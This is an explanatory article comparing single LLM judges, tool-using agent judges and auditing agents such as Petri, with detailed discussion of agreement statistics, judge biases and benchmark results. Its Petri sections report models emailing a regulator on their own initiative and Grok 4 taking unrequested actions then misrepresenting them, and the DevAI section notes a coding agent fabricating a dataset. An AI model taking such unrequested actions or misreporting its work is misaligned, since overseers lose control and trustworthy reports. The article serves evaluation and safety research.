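# AI agents as evaluators of other models, compared with single LLM judges

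## Single judges, agent judges and auditing agents: what they are and how they are graded

Developers of AI systems now routinely use one AI model to grade another. They use the grades to rank models on leaderboards, select training examples and provide a reward signal for training new models. Safety teams also use them to look for deception or sabotage before a release. Researchers still check AI graders against human graders, but people are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference answer, are cheap but do badly on open-ended writing, where two good answers may share almost no phrases.

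Most AI graders are large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In the simplest setup, one LLM reads a finished output and gives a verdict. More recently, researchers have built evaluators from AI agents, which are LLMs that work toward a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. These evaluators can open the files listed in another agent's report of its work, or hold a long conversation with a model to test it for deception. The model or agent being evaluated is usually called the target.

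### The single judge

A single judge is one language model that reads fixed material and returns a score, a preference or a critique. The literature calls the method "LLM-as-a-Judge". In the notation of You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, it is a function:

y = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being evaluated, which may be an answer, a summary or a transcript (the record of what a target said and did). C is the context the evaluation's designer supplies, such as a rubric of written criteria or a correct answer, and y is the verdict. The judge gets no evidence beyond x and C, so it relies on what it learned in training for everything else.

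Judges give verdicts in two main formats. In pointwise grading, the judge scores one output on its own, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it compares two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between them. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 6 models takes 15 verdicts per question and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Pointwise grading scales better, but it can miss small differences between outputs, and absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

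One of their examples starts with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, an early open model, repeats a phrase about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B further trained on conversations, writes a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 judges both conversations and prefers Vicuna's, calling it relevant and accurate. The preference is sensible, but the praise for accuracy is wrong because Vicuna's answer says bond purchases raise borrowing costs, when they normally lower them. Nothing in x or C would have corrected GPT-4, and it did not catch the error from its own knowledge.

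Changing C alone can change the verdict a great deal. On a small set of maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when they had GPT-4 first solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers, then added its solution to the prompt as a reference.

### The agent judge

Sometimes no wording of the prompt will help, because the decisive evidence is somewhere else. You and colleagues distinguish two cases. The evidence may lie in the state of the world, for instance in whether a file exists or a program runs. Or the verdict may turn on a fact that the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. An agent judge is an evaluator that runs its own checks on finished work before it gives a verdict, and the survey describes it as a loop:

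1. Choose a check, aₜ, according to a policy π that depends on the current state of the evaluation, sₜ.
2. Observe the result, oₜ.
3. Update the state: sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).
4. Decide whether to stop or to go round again.
5. After the last step, T, give the verdict y = g(s_T).

One test task in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) requires a coding agent to generate images at 1080p resolution and save them in a folder called "results". Suppose the coding agent's log ends with a success message. A single judge that has only the log can consider whether the message is plausible. An agent judge lists the folder, finds two image files and reads their dimensions, which are 1024 by 1024 pixels. It then rules the requirement unmet and stops, because no further check could change the answer.

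None of this requires much autonomy. The policy π can be a fixed script and T a fixed number, so a program that always runs a test suite and gives the results to a language model for a verdict qualifies. For You and colleagues, the boundary depends on whether some operation obtains evidence, tests a specific claim or re-examines an earlier judgment, and whether a later step uses the result. They sort common procedures roughly as follows.

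| Procedure | Agent judge? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model scores an output, with or without written reasoning | No | There is no separate check |
| Several models score the same output and vote | No | The votes repeat one overall judgment |
| The same, with each model playing a different persona | No | A role name is not a checking task |
| A model writes a plan for checking and never carries it out | No | The plan yields no findings |
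| A fixed search or test runs before the verdict | Yes | The verdict uses the result |
| Separate verifiers each test a different claim | Yes | Each has its own question to settle |
| A model reads another's critique and reassesses | Yes | The later judgment uses the earlier finding |

The last row is debatable. Two copies of a model that argue over an essay and then revise their scores pass this test, although neither has looked at anything outside x and C. It is clearer to call several models that debate, vote or review one another's verdicts a "judge panel", and to reserve "agent judge" for an evaluator that fetches evidence.

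The literature uses these terms less carefully. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) gives the core insight of Agent-as-a-Judge as "employing multiple AI perspectives", which describes a panel. In the January 2026 version of their survey, You et al. observed that researchers often apply the word "agent" loosely, and they ranked systems by autonomy, from fixed workflows up to judges that rewrite their own criteria. The November version has the stricter test about checks and results. A claim that "Agent-as-a-Judge" beats a single judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers built.

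Agent judges also differ less from single judges than the names suggest. In the system of Zhuge and colleagues, some modules map a software project and locate and read the relevant files. Another module then uses what they found to decide whether the requirement is satisfied, so it is in effect a single judge with more information in its context C.

### Verifying finished work and eliciting new behaviour

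The term "agent evaluator" covers two jobs. An agent judge verifies existing work against an existing requirement, so an answer exists before it starts. An auditing agent tries to elicit a behavior, such as deceiving a user, to find out whether a target model would ever do it when nobody yet has an example. It starts from a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario or suspicion. It then invents a situation based on that instruction, plays the other parts in it and adjusts to what the target does.

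Verifying agents and auditing agents fail in different ways. A verifying agent can misread its evidence or stop too early. An auditing agent can miss misbehaviour that appears only in situations it didn't think to test, and it can also provoke behaviour that no ordinary user would meet. The distinction is less clear when an agent judge runs submitted software on inputs it invents, since that also creates new behaviour. Even then, the judge is checking a given piece of work against a given requirement, whereas the auditor has only a suspicion to investigate.

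After an auditing agent produces a transcript, a single judge usually decides whether it shows misbehaviour. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool released in October 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an auditor model converses with the target, then a separate judge model scores each transcript on scales such as deception. Anthropic kept this division in the third version, released in 2026. Here the transcript is x and the scoring instructions are C, so the final step of the audit has the same weaknesses as single judges.

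Eliciting is the older of the two jobs. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a trained classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The following year, Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on the answers with those of human experts. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the single judge with a group of models that discuss an answer before voting. In October 2024, Zhuge and colleagues introduced the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" for an agent that checks the work of coding agents. Yu describes this history as one line of progress, from word-counting metrics through single judges and debates to agents, but leaves out red teaming,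 from which the auditing agents descend.

### Agreement, and how to correct it for chance

Researchers usually grade an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with a human reference. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of its verdicts that match the reference.

The agreement rate between a judge and a human reviewer can mislead badly. Suppose the human reads 100 transcripts and marks 10 as misbehaviour. The judge also marks 10, but only 4 are the same ones. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, so the agreement rate is 88%. A judge that never marked anything would have a higher agreement rate, 90%, while missing all 10 transcripts the human marked.

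Cohen's kappa is the standard correction:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters flagged at the same overall rates but chose transcripts at random. In the example, each rater flags 10%, so by chance they would both flag 1% of transcripts and both pass 81%, which makes Pₑ 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which means the observed agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For the judge that never flags, Pₑ equals Pₒ and kappa is 0. If misbehaviour had been common and each rater had flagged 50 transcripts, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

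Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formula α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On the 100 transcripts, alpha is 0.34, nearly the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and on any kind of scale, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains. On a five-point interval scale, it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a far worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5, which plain kappa cannot do.

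Correcting for chance agreement can lower published figures considerably. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset on which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Zhuge and colleagues warn about their own agreement figures for the same reason. Their single judge matched the human consensus on 84% of requirements for a coding system called MetaGPT, but MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the consensus on 78%. Kappa calculated from their published rates is about 0.52.

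When the behaviour is very rare, Pₑ approaches 1, and a handful of disagreements can bring kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on one category of violation and scored just under zero on two others. The paper attributes such scores largely to the scarcity of violations in some categories. That explanation is consistent with how kappa is calculated, but the judge may still be poor, because a judge that misses every rare violation gets a similar score. The same problem affects human raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined four text-labelling studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and found that human coders agreed more than 85% of the time but had an alpha below 0.45.

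Because people disagree with one another, a judge's agreement with humans is usually compared with how well humans agree among themselves, not with perfect agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five expert annotators. Zheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison famous when they reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. If both are included, with the changed verdicts counted as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random choice. GPT-4 still agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, but the "over 80%" figure depends on the exclusions.

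Comparing totals instead of individual verdicts can also mislead. On a second coding system, OpenHands, the agent judge of Zhuge and colleagues found 42.6% of requirements met, and the human consensus found 42.9%. Yu reports this gap as the agent judge differing from humans "only 0.3% of the time", but it differed on nearly one requirement in ten. The totals were close because the errors in each direction almost cancelled out.

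### Recall and false positives

For rare misbehaviour, recall and the false-positive rate are more informative. Recall is the share of real cases that an evaluator flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The judge in the example above flagged 4 of 10 real cases, a recall of 40%, and 6 of 90 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of 6.7%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) works out what these rates do to an estimate of how often a target misbehaves:

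measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

When the true rate is 10%, the example judge reports exactly 10%, because its six misses and six false alarms cancel. When the true rate is 1%, it reports 7%, and almost all of its flags are wrong. The judge also understates differences between models. If one model misbehaves in 10% of cases and another in 30%, it reports 10% and about 17%. It multiplies every true difference by its recall minus its false-positive rate, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 0.33 here and zero for a judge that never flags.

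Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on how the classifier's flags are used. Perez and colleagues recommend that if a classifier has many false positives, researchers use it only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm. They consider false negatives worse, since a missed failure stays hidden, and suggest lowering the threshold for a flag even though this produces more false alarms. At scale, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Their half a million questions yielded 18,444 flagged replies, and a false-positive rate of 1% would account for nearly 5,000 of them.

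An auditing agent is harder to grade than a judge because its recall has an unknown denominator. A judge's recall can be measured on a fixed set of transcripts that people label, but an auditor's recall covers everything the target might do, and nobody has that list unless researchers have planted a behaviour on purpose. Agent judges have had a different problem, which is that the common benchmarks for judges consist of fixed pairs of responses, and You and colleagues point out that these only partly capture skill at seeking evidence. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which its paper describes as the first benchmark specifically for agent judges, has 155 tasks and 516 recorded agent runs to verify. Its search tasks depend on the live web, so a bad connection can affect a judge's score.

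### Four biases

An evaluator can agree with humans most of the time and still have a consistent bias, which matters when two targets are closely matched. Four such biases recur in the literature, and *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes them in its list of about a dozen.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, such as coming first. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. Bandwagon bias is a tendency to side with a reported majority. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tests for it by telling the judge that 85% of people believe one of the systems is better. Self-preference, which many papers call self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models.

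Position bias is easy to measure by swapping the order of the answers and asking the judge again. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Self-preference is much harder to measure. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, but Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that this was a bias, because their data were limited and it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

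Those models date from 2023, but newer judges show the same biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference in judges that handle images as well as text, and verbosity bias was more serious than position bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds that verbosity bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one provider's judge may not work on another's.

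## The case for judges that gather their own evidence

The case for agent judges is that a single judge cannot check whether a program ran, a file exists or a cited study supports a claim, so it can only rate how plausible each of these is. You et al. call this a "closed-world limit" and point out that a judge relying on what it learned in training may also unfairly reject a valid approach it has never seen.

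Zhuge and colleagues proposed agent judges because they were dissatisfied with existing benchmarks. SWE-bench, for example, asks coding agents to fix reported bugs in real software but records only whether the final fix works. They compare this to testing a student with multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to how the student thinks. They wanted a grader that follows the work step by step, as a human reviewer does, but costs less.

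### How the judge checks one requirement

To test the idea, Zhuge and colleagues created DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks. Each task has a request in plain language and a list of requirements. There are 365 requirements across the set, and an agent either meets each one or doesn't. In one task, the agent has to write a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech. The task's seven requirements include loading a named dataset, building a specified type of neural network and saving the recognition accuracy in a text file at results/metrics/recognition_accuracy.txt. Many requirements have prerequisites. Saving the accuracy, for example, depends on the network and on an earlier step that extracts features from the audio.

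The judge has five modules, and on the accuracy requirement they would work roughly like this:

1. **Graph** maps the project's files, modules and dependencies, and splits the code into snippets.
2. **Locate** takes the map and the requirement and returns up to five file paths. Here it should return the accuracy file, and perhaps the script that writes it.
3. **Read** opens those files. It handles 33 formats, including code, images, video and documents.
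4. **Retrieve** goes through the coding agent's transcript for the most recent steps in which the agent ran, loaded or saved those files, and extracts any errors or warnings.
5. **Ask** gives the requirement and the collected evidence to a language model, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and cites specific code or output in support.

Suppose the text file contains a believable number, but the training script crashed on its last run. The file alone would support a verdict of "satisfied". The error message in the transcript gives the language model a reason to doubt where the number came from.

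None of these modules runs the code. The judge uses the files a program left behind and, when the transcript is available, the messages in it to infer whether the program worked.

The original design had eight modules. Zhuge and colleagues added them one at a time, measured the judge's agreement with human experts on the work of one coding agent, OpenHands, and removed the modules that lowered it.

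| Module added | Agreement with experts | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | 65.0% | Yes |
| Graph | 76.0% | Yes |
| Read | 82.2% | Yes |
| Locate | 90.4% | Yes |
| Search | 86.1% | No |
| Retrieve | 90.2% | Yes |
| Planning | 88.5% | No |
| Memory | 88.0% | No |

Memory let the judge build on its earlier verdicts. But requirements depend on one another, and once the judge had approved an early one, it seems to have been too ready to approve later ones, so one mistake could lead to several. Planning let the judge choose its next actions, but the plans were unstable, so the evidence they produced was inconsistent. These explanations are the researchers' guesses, which they did not test separately. They looked more closely at search, which fetched the three most relevant code snippets. Two other search algorithms also lowered agreement, probably because the projects were so small that all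 the code usually fitted in one prompt.

Retrieve made no real difference for OpenHands, but for another coding agent, GPT-Pilot, it raised agreement from 83.9% to 86.6%. When the judge read a transcript without its end, where the final state of the project tends to appear, agreement for GPT-Pilot fell to 82.5%.

Without planning, the final design follows a largely fixed procedure, so the gains came more from access to files than from autonomy. The size of each module's gain depends on the order in which the researchers added the modules. The 90% agreement rate is also a little inflated, because they chose the modules by their agreement on the same OpenHands work used to calculate it. The choice of language model mattered less than the modules. Replacing GPT-4o, which the researchers otherwise used throughout, with each of three other models of the time gave agreement rates between 87.8%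 and 93.0%.

### The DevAI experiment

MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, three open-source coding agents, attempted every task. All three ran on GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task. Three experts, who also co-wrote the paper, then graded the results.

In the first round the experts worked separately for 58 hours in total. They had few instructions, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted to capture the biases of ordinary human grading. Any two experts disagreed on between 10% and 30% of the requirements. They then debated their disagreements for another 28.5 hours until they reached a consensus, which became the study's reference.

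The experts' notes explain some of the disagreement. One expert required code to run and do its job, and set up a way to run it if the coding agent had not. Another judged the code only by reading it. The human reference is therefore based partly on reading code without running it, which agent judges are supposed to improve on. Ten graduate students with no connection to the project provide some outside support for the reference. They graded seven of the OpenHands tasks, and their majority vote matched the experts' consensus on 95% of the requirements.

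The two AI judges graded the same work, once without the coding agent's transcript and once with it. The table shows their agreement with the consensus, with Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published rates, in brackets.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge, no transcript | 84.2% (0.52) | 65.3% (0.25) | 60.4% (0.11) |
| Agent judge, no transcript | 88.5% (0.68) | 83.9% (0.68) | 90.4% (0.80) |
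| Single judge, with transcript | 68.9% (0.18) | 71.9% (0.42) | 70.8% (0.40) |
| Agent judge, with transcript | 92.1% (0.77) | 86.6% (0.73) | 90.2% (0.80) |
| Average individual expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The figures people usually quote are the averages with the transcript, about 90% for the agent judge and 70% for the single judge. Without the transcript, the averages are 88% and 70%. These results may be more useful, since the researchers note that they collected the transcripts by hand and that such records are hard to get in practice.

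Zhuge and colleagues also conclude that the agent judge could be more useful than the average human evaluator working alone. That conclusion depends heavily on one expert, who matched the consensus only 76% to 83% of the time. The other two scored between 87% and 93%, about the same as the agent judge. But the experts had an advantage, because the paper measures them against a consensus they helped write. The agent judge seems to have done about as well as one careful expert, and worse than three experts voting.

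### What a judge that always says no would score

A judge that rejected every requirement in DevAI would agree with the experts more often if a requirement counted as met only when its prerequisites were also met. With each requirement considered on its own, the experts found that MetaGPT met 22.13%, GPT-Pilot 44.80% and OpenHands 42.89%. With prerequisites included, the figures fall to 6.55%, 28.96% and 28.68%. Under that stricter count, the judge that rejected everything would agree with the experts on 93% of MetaGPT's requirements, more than either AI judge did.

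The paper does not say which count the agreement rate uses, but it must be the one in which each requirement is counted on its own. Under the stricter count, the single judge without the transcript found that OpenHands met 2.18% of requirements, while the experts found that it met 28.68%. Even if those two sets had no requirement in common, the judge and the experts would disagree on only 30.86% of requirements, so agreement would be at least 69%. The published rate is 60.4%, which is too low for the stricter count.

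On that count, always answering "not satisfied" scores 77.9% for MetaGPT, 55.2% for GPT-Pilot and 57.1% for OpenHands. The single judge beats this baseline by 3 to 10 points without the transcript, but with the transcript it scores 9 points below the baseline on MetaGPT. The agent judge beats the baseline by 11 to 33 points across both conditions. Correcting for the imbalance therefore strengthens the case for the agent judge, because a judge could get much of the single judge's 70% agreement without looking at anything.

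Zhuge and colleagues deal with the imbalance by plotting precision-recall curves. Precision is the share of a judge's "satisfied" verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of met requirements that the judge marks "satisfied". Neither measure counts correct "not satisfied" verdicts, so a judge that rejects everything has a recall of zero. The curve shows how precision changes as the judge's threshold for "satisfied" drops, which a single agreement rate cannot show.

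The published rates determine each judge's precision and recall. When evaluating OpenHands without the transcript, the agent judge has precision and recall of about 89%, while the single judge has 64% precision and 17% recall. The single judge missed five of every six requirements that OpenHands had met, presumably because it could not find the files.

Giving the single judge the transcript helped on two of the three coding agents but hurt on the third, MetaGPT. There, the judge's precision fell from 66% to 34%, so about two in three of its "satisfied" verdicts were wrong. The judge may have accepted the agent's own account of its success, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

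The agent judge made mistakes of its own. One requirement was that a script tune its learning rate and batch size. The judge accepted the script after confirming that it set both numbers, but the experts took "tuned" to mean that the script should adjust them. In another case, OpenHands made up a dataset instead of using the news articles specified in the task. Zhuge and colleagues write that the judge checked the file's path and contents and accepted the data as real. (Their table lists the two verdicts the other way round, so either the table or the explanation contains an error.) In both cases the judge had opened the right file, and the difficult part was deciding what its contents proved.

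### The tools that judges use

Reading files is only one way to gather evidence. You et al. reviewed 34 judges that use tools and counted 60 uses of different tool types. Code execution and search were much more common than the rest.

| Tool | What it lets a judge check | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code execution | Whether a program or calculation works | AgentV-RL runs Python while it verifies a solution |
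| Web search | Whether outside sources support a claim | TALE looks for evidence, reflects on it and searches again |
| Local search | What a log, table or document collection contains | Auto-Eval Judge searches an agent's logs for proof |
| Vision models and image operations | Details in a picture or on a page | ARM-Thinker crops images and opens document pages |
| Mathematical solvers | Whether each step of an argument holds | MATH-VF turns informal reasoning into formal statements |
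| Shell and computer use | How software behaves when someone runs it | CodeVisionary combines runtime, interface and web checks |

The simplest judges choose a tool by rule, for instance by sending every calculation to a Python interpreter. Others rely on the language model by default and search only when the evidence in the prompt seems insufficient. More adaptive judges use each result to choose the next check. A few create new evidence, for example by writing a test for a program or clicking through an application to see how it responds.

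The case for judges that gather their own evidence is strongest when something outside the text can settle the question. On benchmarks of fixed response pairs, You et al. find no uniform advantage for agent judges.

### Newer judges of code and office work

DevAI dates from 2024, and both its coding agents and its judge are far behind current systems. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer judge, GPT-5.5 running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their benchmark has 842 tasks in fields from software engineering to marketing and finance, each with a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria. Some criteria concern the files an agent produces, and others concern how it worked, such as whether it tested a fix. The judge inspects both the final workspace and the transcript.

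The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 50 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had attempted. The judge agreed with the humans on about 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other on 3.3% of decisions, nearly as often as they disagreed with the humans. The constant-answer test is less of a worry here than on DevAI, because the kappa implies that humans passed roughly three-quarters of the items, so a judge that passed everything would have scored about 76%.

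This result is better than the agent judge's on DevAI, but it is hard to say how much the tools contributed, because no single LLM judge was run on the same test. Two experts had also revised the checklists beforehand, splitting complicated criteria into separate items and replacing vague wording with explicit conditions, which would make the work easier for any judge.

Small errors also add up when a task counts as complete only if it passes every item, as in the benchmark's main score. If a judge had an independent 3.5% chance of error on each of ten items, about 30% of tasks would contain at least one wrong decision. In practice, the judge's totals were fairly close to the human ones. With written guidance for the task, Opus 4.8 met every criterion for the finished work on 52% and 56% of tasks in the judge's two runs, compared with 54% according to humans. It met every criterion for how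 it worked on 26% and 20% of tasks in the judge's runs, compared with 20% according to humans.

Li and colleagues also had a different agent judge, Sonnet 5.5 running inside Anthropic's Claude Code, grade three models on the same 50 tasks. It ranked them in the same order as GPT-5.5 did, but its totals were very different. For example, it passed Opus 4.8 on 30% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 had passed it on 52%. The 96% agreement therefore applies to one judge, and another model with similar tools may apply the same checklist much more harshly.

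### Judges of web and computer-use tasks

Agents that operate websites and desktop programs are harder to judge because a run can involve hundreds of clicks and the important detail may appear on screen only briefly. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* describes the input given to one single-LLM judge of web tasks.

That paper, published in 2026, lists the judge's inputs as the goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning at each step, a structured text version of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. If the agent changed a setting halfway through and the final page doesn't show it, the judge's only evidence of the change is the agent's own account.

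Judges of this kind have been unreliable. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark of 1,302 web-agent runs. Every judge tested on it had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge labeled successful had failed.

One response is for the judge to inspect the computer as well as the recording. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) introduces CUAJudge, which compares the state of the computer before and after the task. It also breaks the task into key points and requires specific screenshots or actions as evidence for each one. The comparison works well for an edited slide deck, because the changes to the file show most of what the agent did.

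*AJ-Bench* goes further and lets the judge explore. For file, database and desktop tasks, it replays an agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state of the computer, which the judge can then inspect with tools. For search tasks, the judge can search the web. Tools raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 59 to 72 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains varied by task, with GPT-5-mini improving by 31 points on slide presentations but only 2 on databases. More rounds of interaction helped, especially the first few, but more reasoning did not reliably help.

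If half the runs in a test succeeded, a judge that always answered "success" would have an F1 of 67, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The file and database runs in *AJ-Bench* are roughly balanced, and GPT-5-mini with tools scored about 67 on both. DeepSeek did better, at about 73. A stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75 overall, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

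The evidence from *AgentHorizon* is more mixed. Lù and colleagues had people record themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions on a computer, then created convincing failures by swapping only the recordings. Each failed example therefore shows a competent person completing the wrong task. In one, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it correctly.

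Models judged the recordings either directly, with all the material in one prompt, or as coding agents that could choose which screenshots and actions to inspect. The table shows balanced accuracy on the harder recordings for the eight models tested both ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

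| Model | Direct | As a coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Only GPT-5.5 gained much, and half the models did worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the software around the model and the way it presents screenshots also changed. It also tests a narrower idea than the one You et al. defend. Both kinds of judge had the same recording and neither could open the applications, so tools could help a judge find evidence in the recording but not gather more.

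Even the best judge made many errors, and error rates differed between successes and failures. GPT-5.5, as a coding agent, rejected 90% of the failures but also 28% of the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B, judging directly, accepted 94% of the successes but also 38% of the failures. Lù and colleagues point out that rejecting successes makes agents look less capable than they are and discards good training examples, while accepting failures puts bad examples into the training data. The judges had the most trouble identifying harmful side effects. In one recording, the person completed the requested project update but posted it to a channel for the whole staff, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged it a success.

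## The case for agents that go looking for harmful behaviour

A judge needs something to grade, whether or not it has tools. Some behaviour that worries safety teams is so rare, or depends on such specific conditions, that no example exists yet. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation in a thousand. A perfect judge that reads 500 ordinary conversations has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one case. If the model deceives people only when it works unsupervised with access to a company's email, and nobody has deployed it that way, the judge could read every conversation on record and find no deception.

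Researchers can build the situation themselves, but this is slow. They have to think of a hypothesis, design a scenario, write the fake emails and documents, set up the tools, run the model, read the transcripts and count the results. Then they revise the scenario and start again. Anthropic argues that the range of possible behaviours now far exceeds what people can test by hand. With an auditing agent, researchers still supply the hypothesis and read the most interesting transcripts, but the agent carries out most of the steps in between. Testing a new idea then takes a researcher minutes.

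### How Petri runs an audit

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, written by the nonprofit that now develops Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, describes an audit roughly as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, often a single paragraph, and gives it to the auditor.
2. The auditor plans a scenario. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), declares any tools the target will have and composes the first user message.
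3. The target replies and may call a tool. No real code runs, because the auditor makes up the tool's output.
4. The auditor reads the reply and writes the next message or tool result. This repeats until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches a limit, which is 30 turns by default.
5. At any point, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch, but the auditor does.
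6. The judge reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise). It justifies each score by citing numbered messages.

One of Anthropic's scenarios from the launch tests whether a model will report wrongdoing it comes across during routine office work. In some versions the supposed wrongdoing is plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. For example, the auditor might invent a confectionery company, make the target its office assistant and give it tools for reading files and sending email. The first message might ask for a summary of some documents for tomorrow's meeting. When the target opened the folder, the auditor would write the documents on the spot, including a sales report, a catering invoice and, several files down, a memo about the sugar in the sweets. The target might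 then summarise them all and do nothing else.

The auditor then goes back to the start and adds a line to the system prompt allowing the target to act on its own judgment. This time the target emails a food regulator. The judge reads both branches on one timeline, with the branching point marked. It might give a high score for drastic action nobody requested and a low score for deception, since the target hid nothing.

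Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report harmless practices like these, and suggests that they were following familiar story patterns more than weighing the harm. It also varied the scenario to see what drove the behaviour. When the system prompt no longer encouraged independent action, every model's whistleblowing score fell to its lowest or nearly its lowest level. GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge working from existing transcripts could not run this experiment, because it requires running the models again under changed conditions.

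The auditor's freedom to improvise also makes such experiments noisier. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri by default invents new data, user replies and software around the target for each run, so two runs of the same scenario can differ in many ways at once. An audit can also go wrong, so the judge scores the audit as well as the target, including whether the auditor ran a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop and how realistic the setup looked. Meridian Labs advises users to check these results before trusting the target's scores.

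### What the scores can and cannot measure

At launch in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models on each of 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5, but Sonnet's responses often included speculation about whether it was being tested, which complicates the comparison.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once against each target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. In its transcripts, it repeatedly did things nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

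Those 1,086 scores hold less information than 1,086 separate tests would. A second and third judge reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks, but all three score the same behaviour. Two auditors that start from the same seed will probably also produce similar situations. The effective sample for measuring how a model behaves across different situations is closer to 181.

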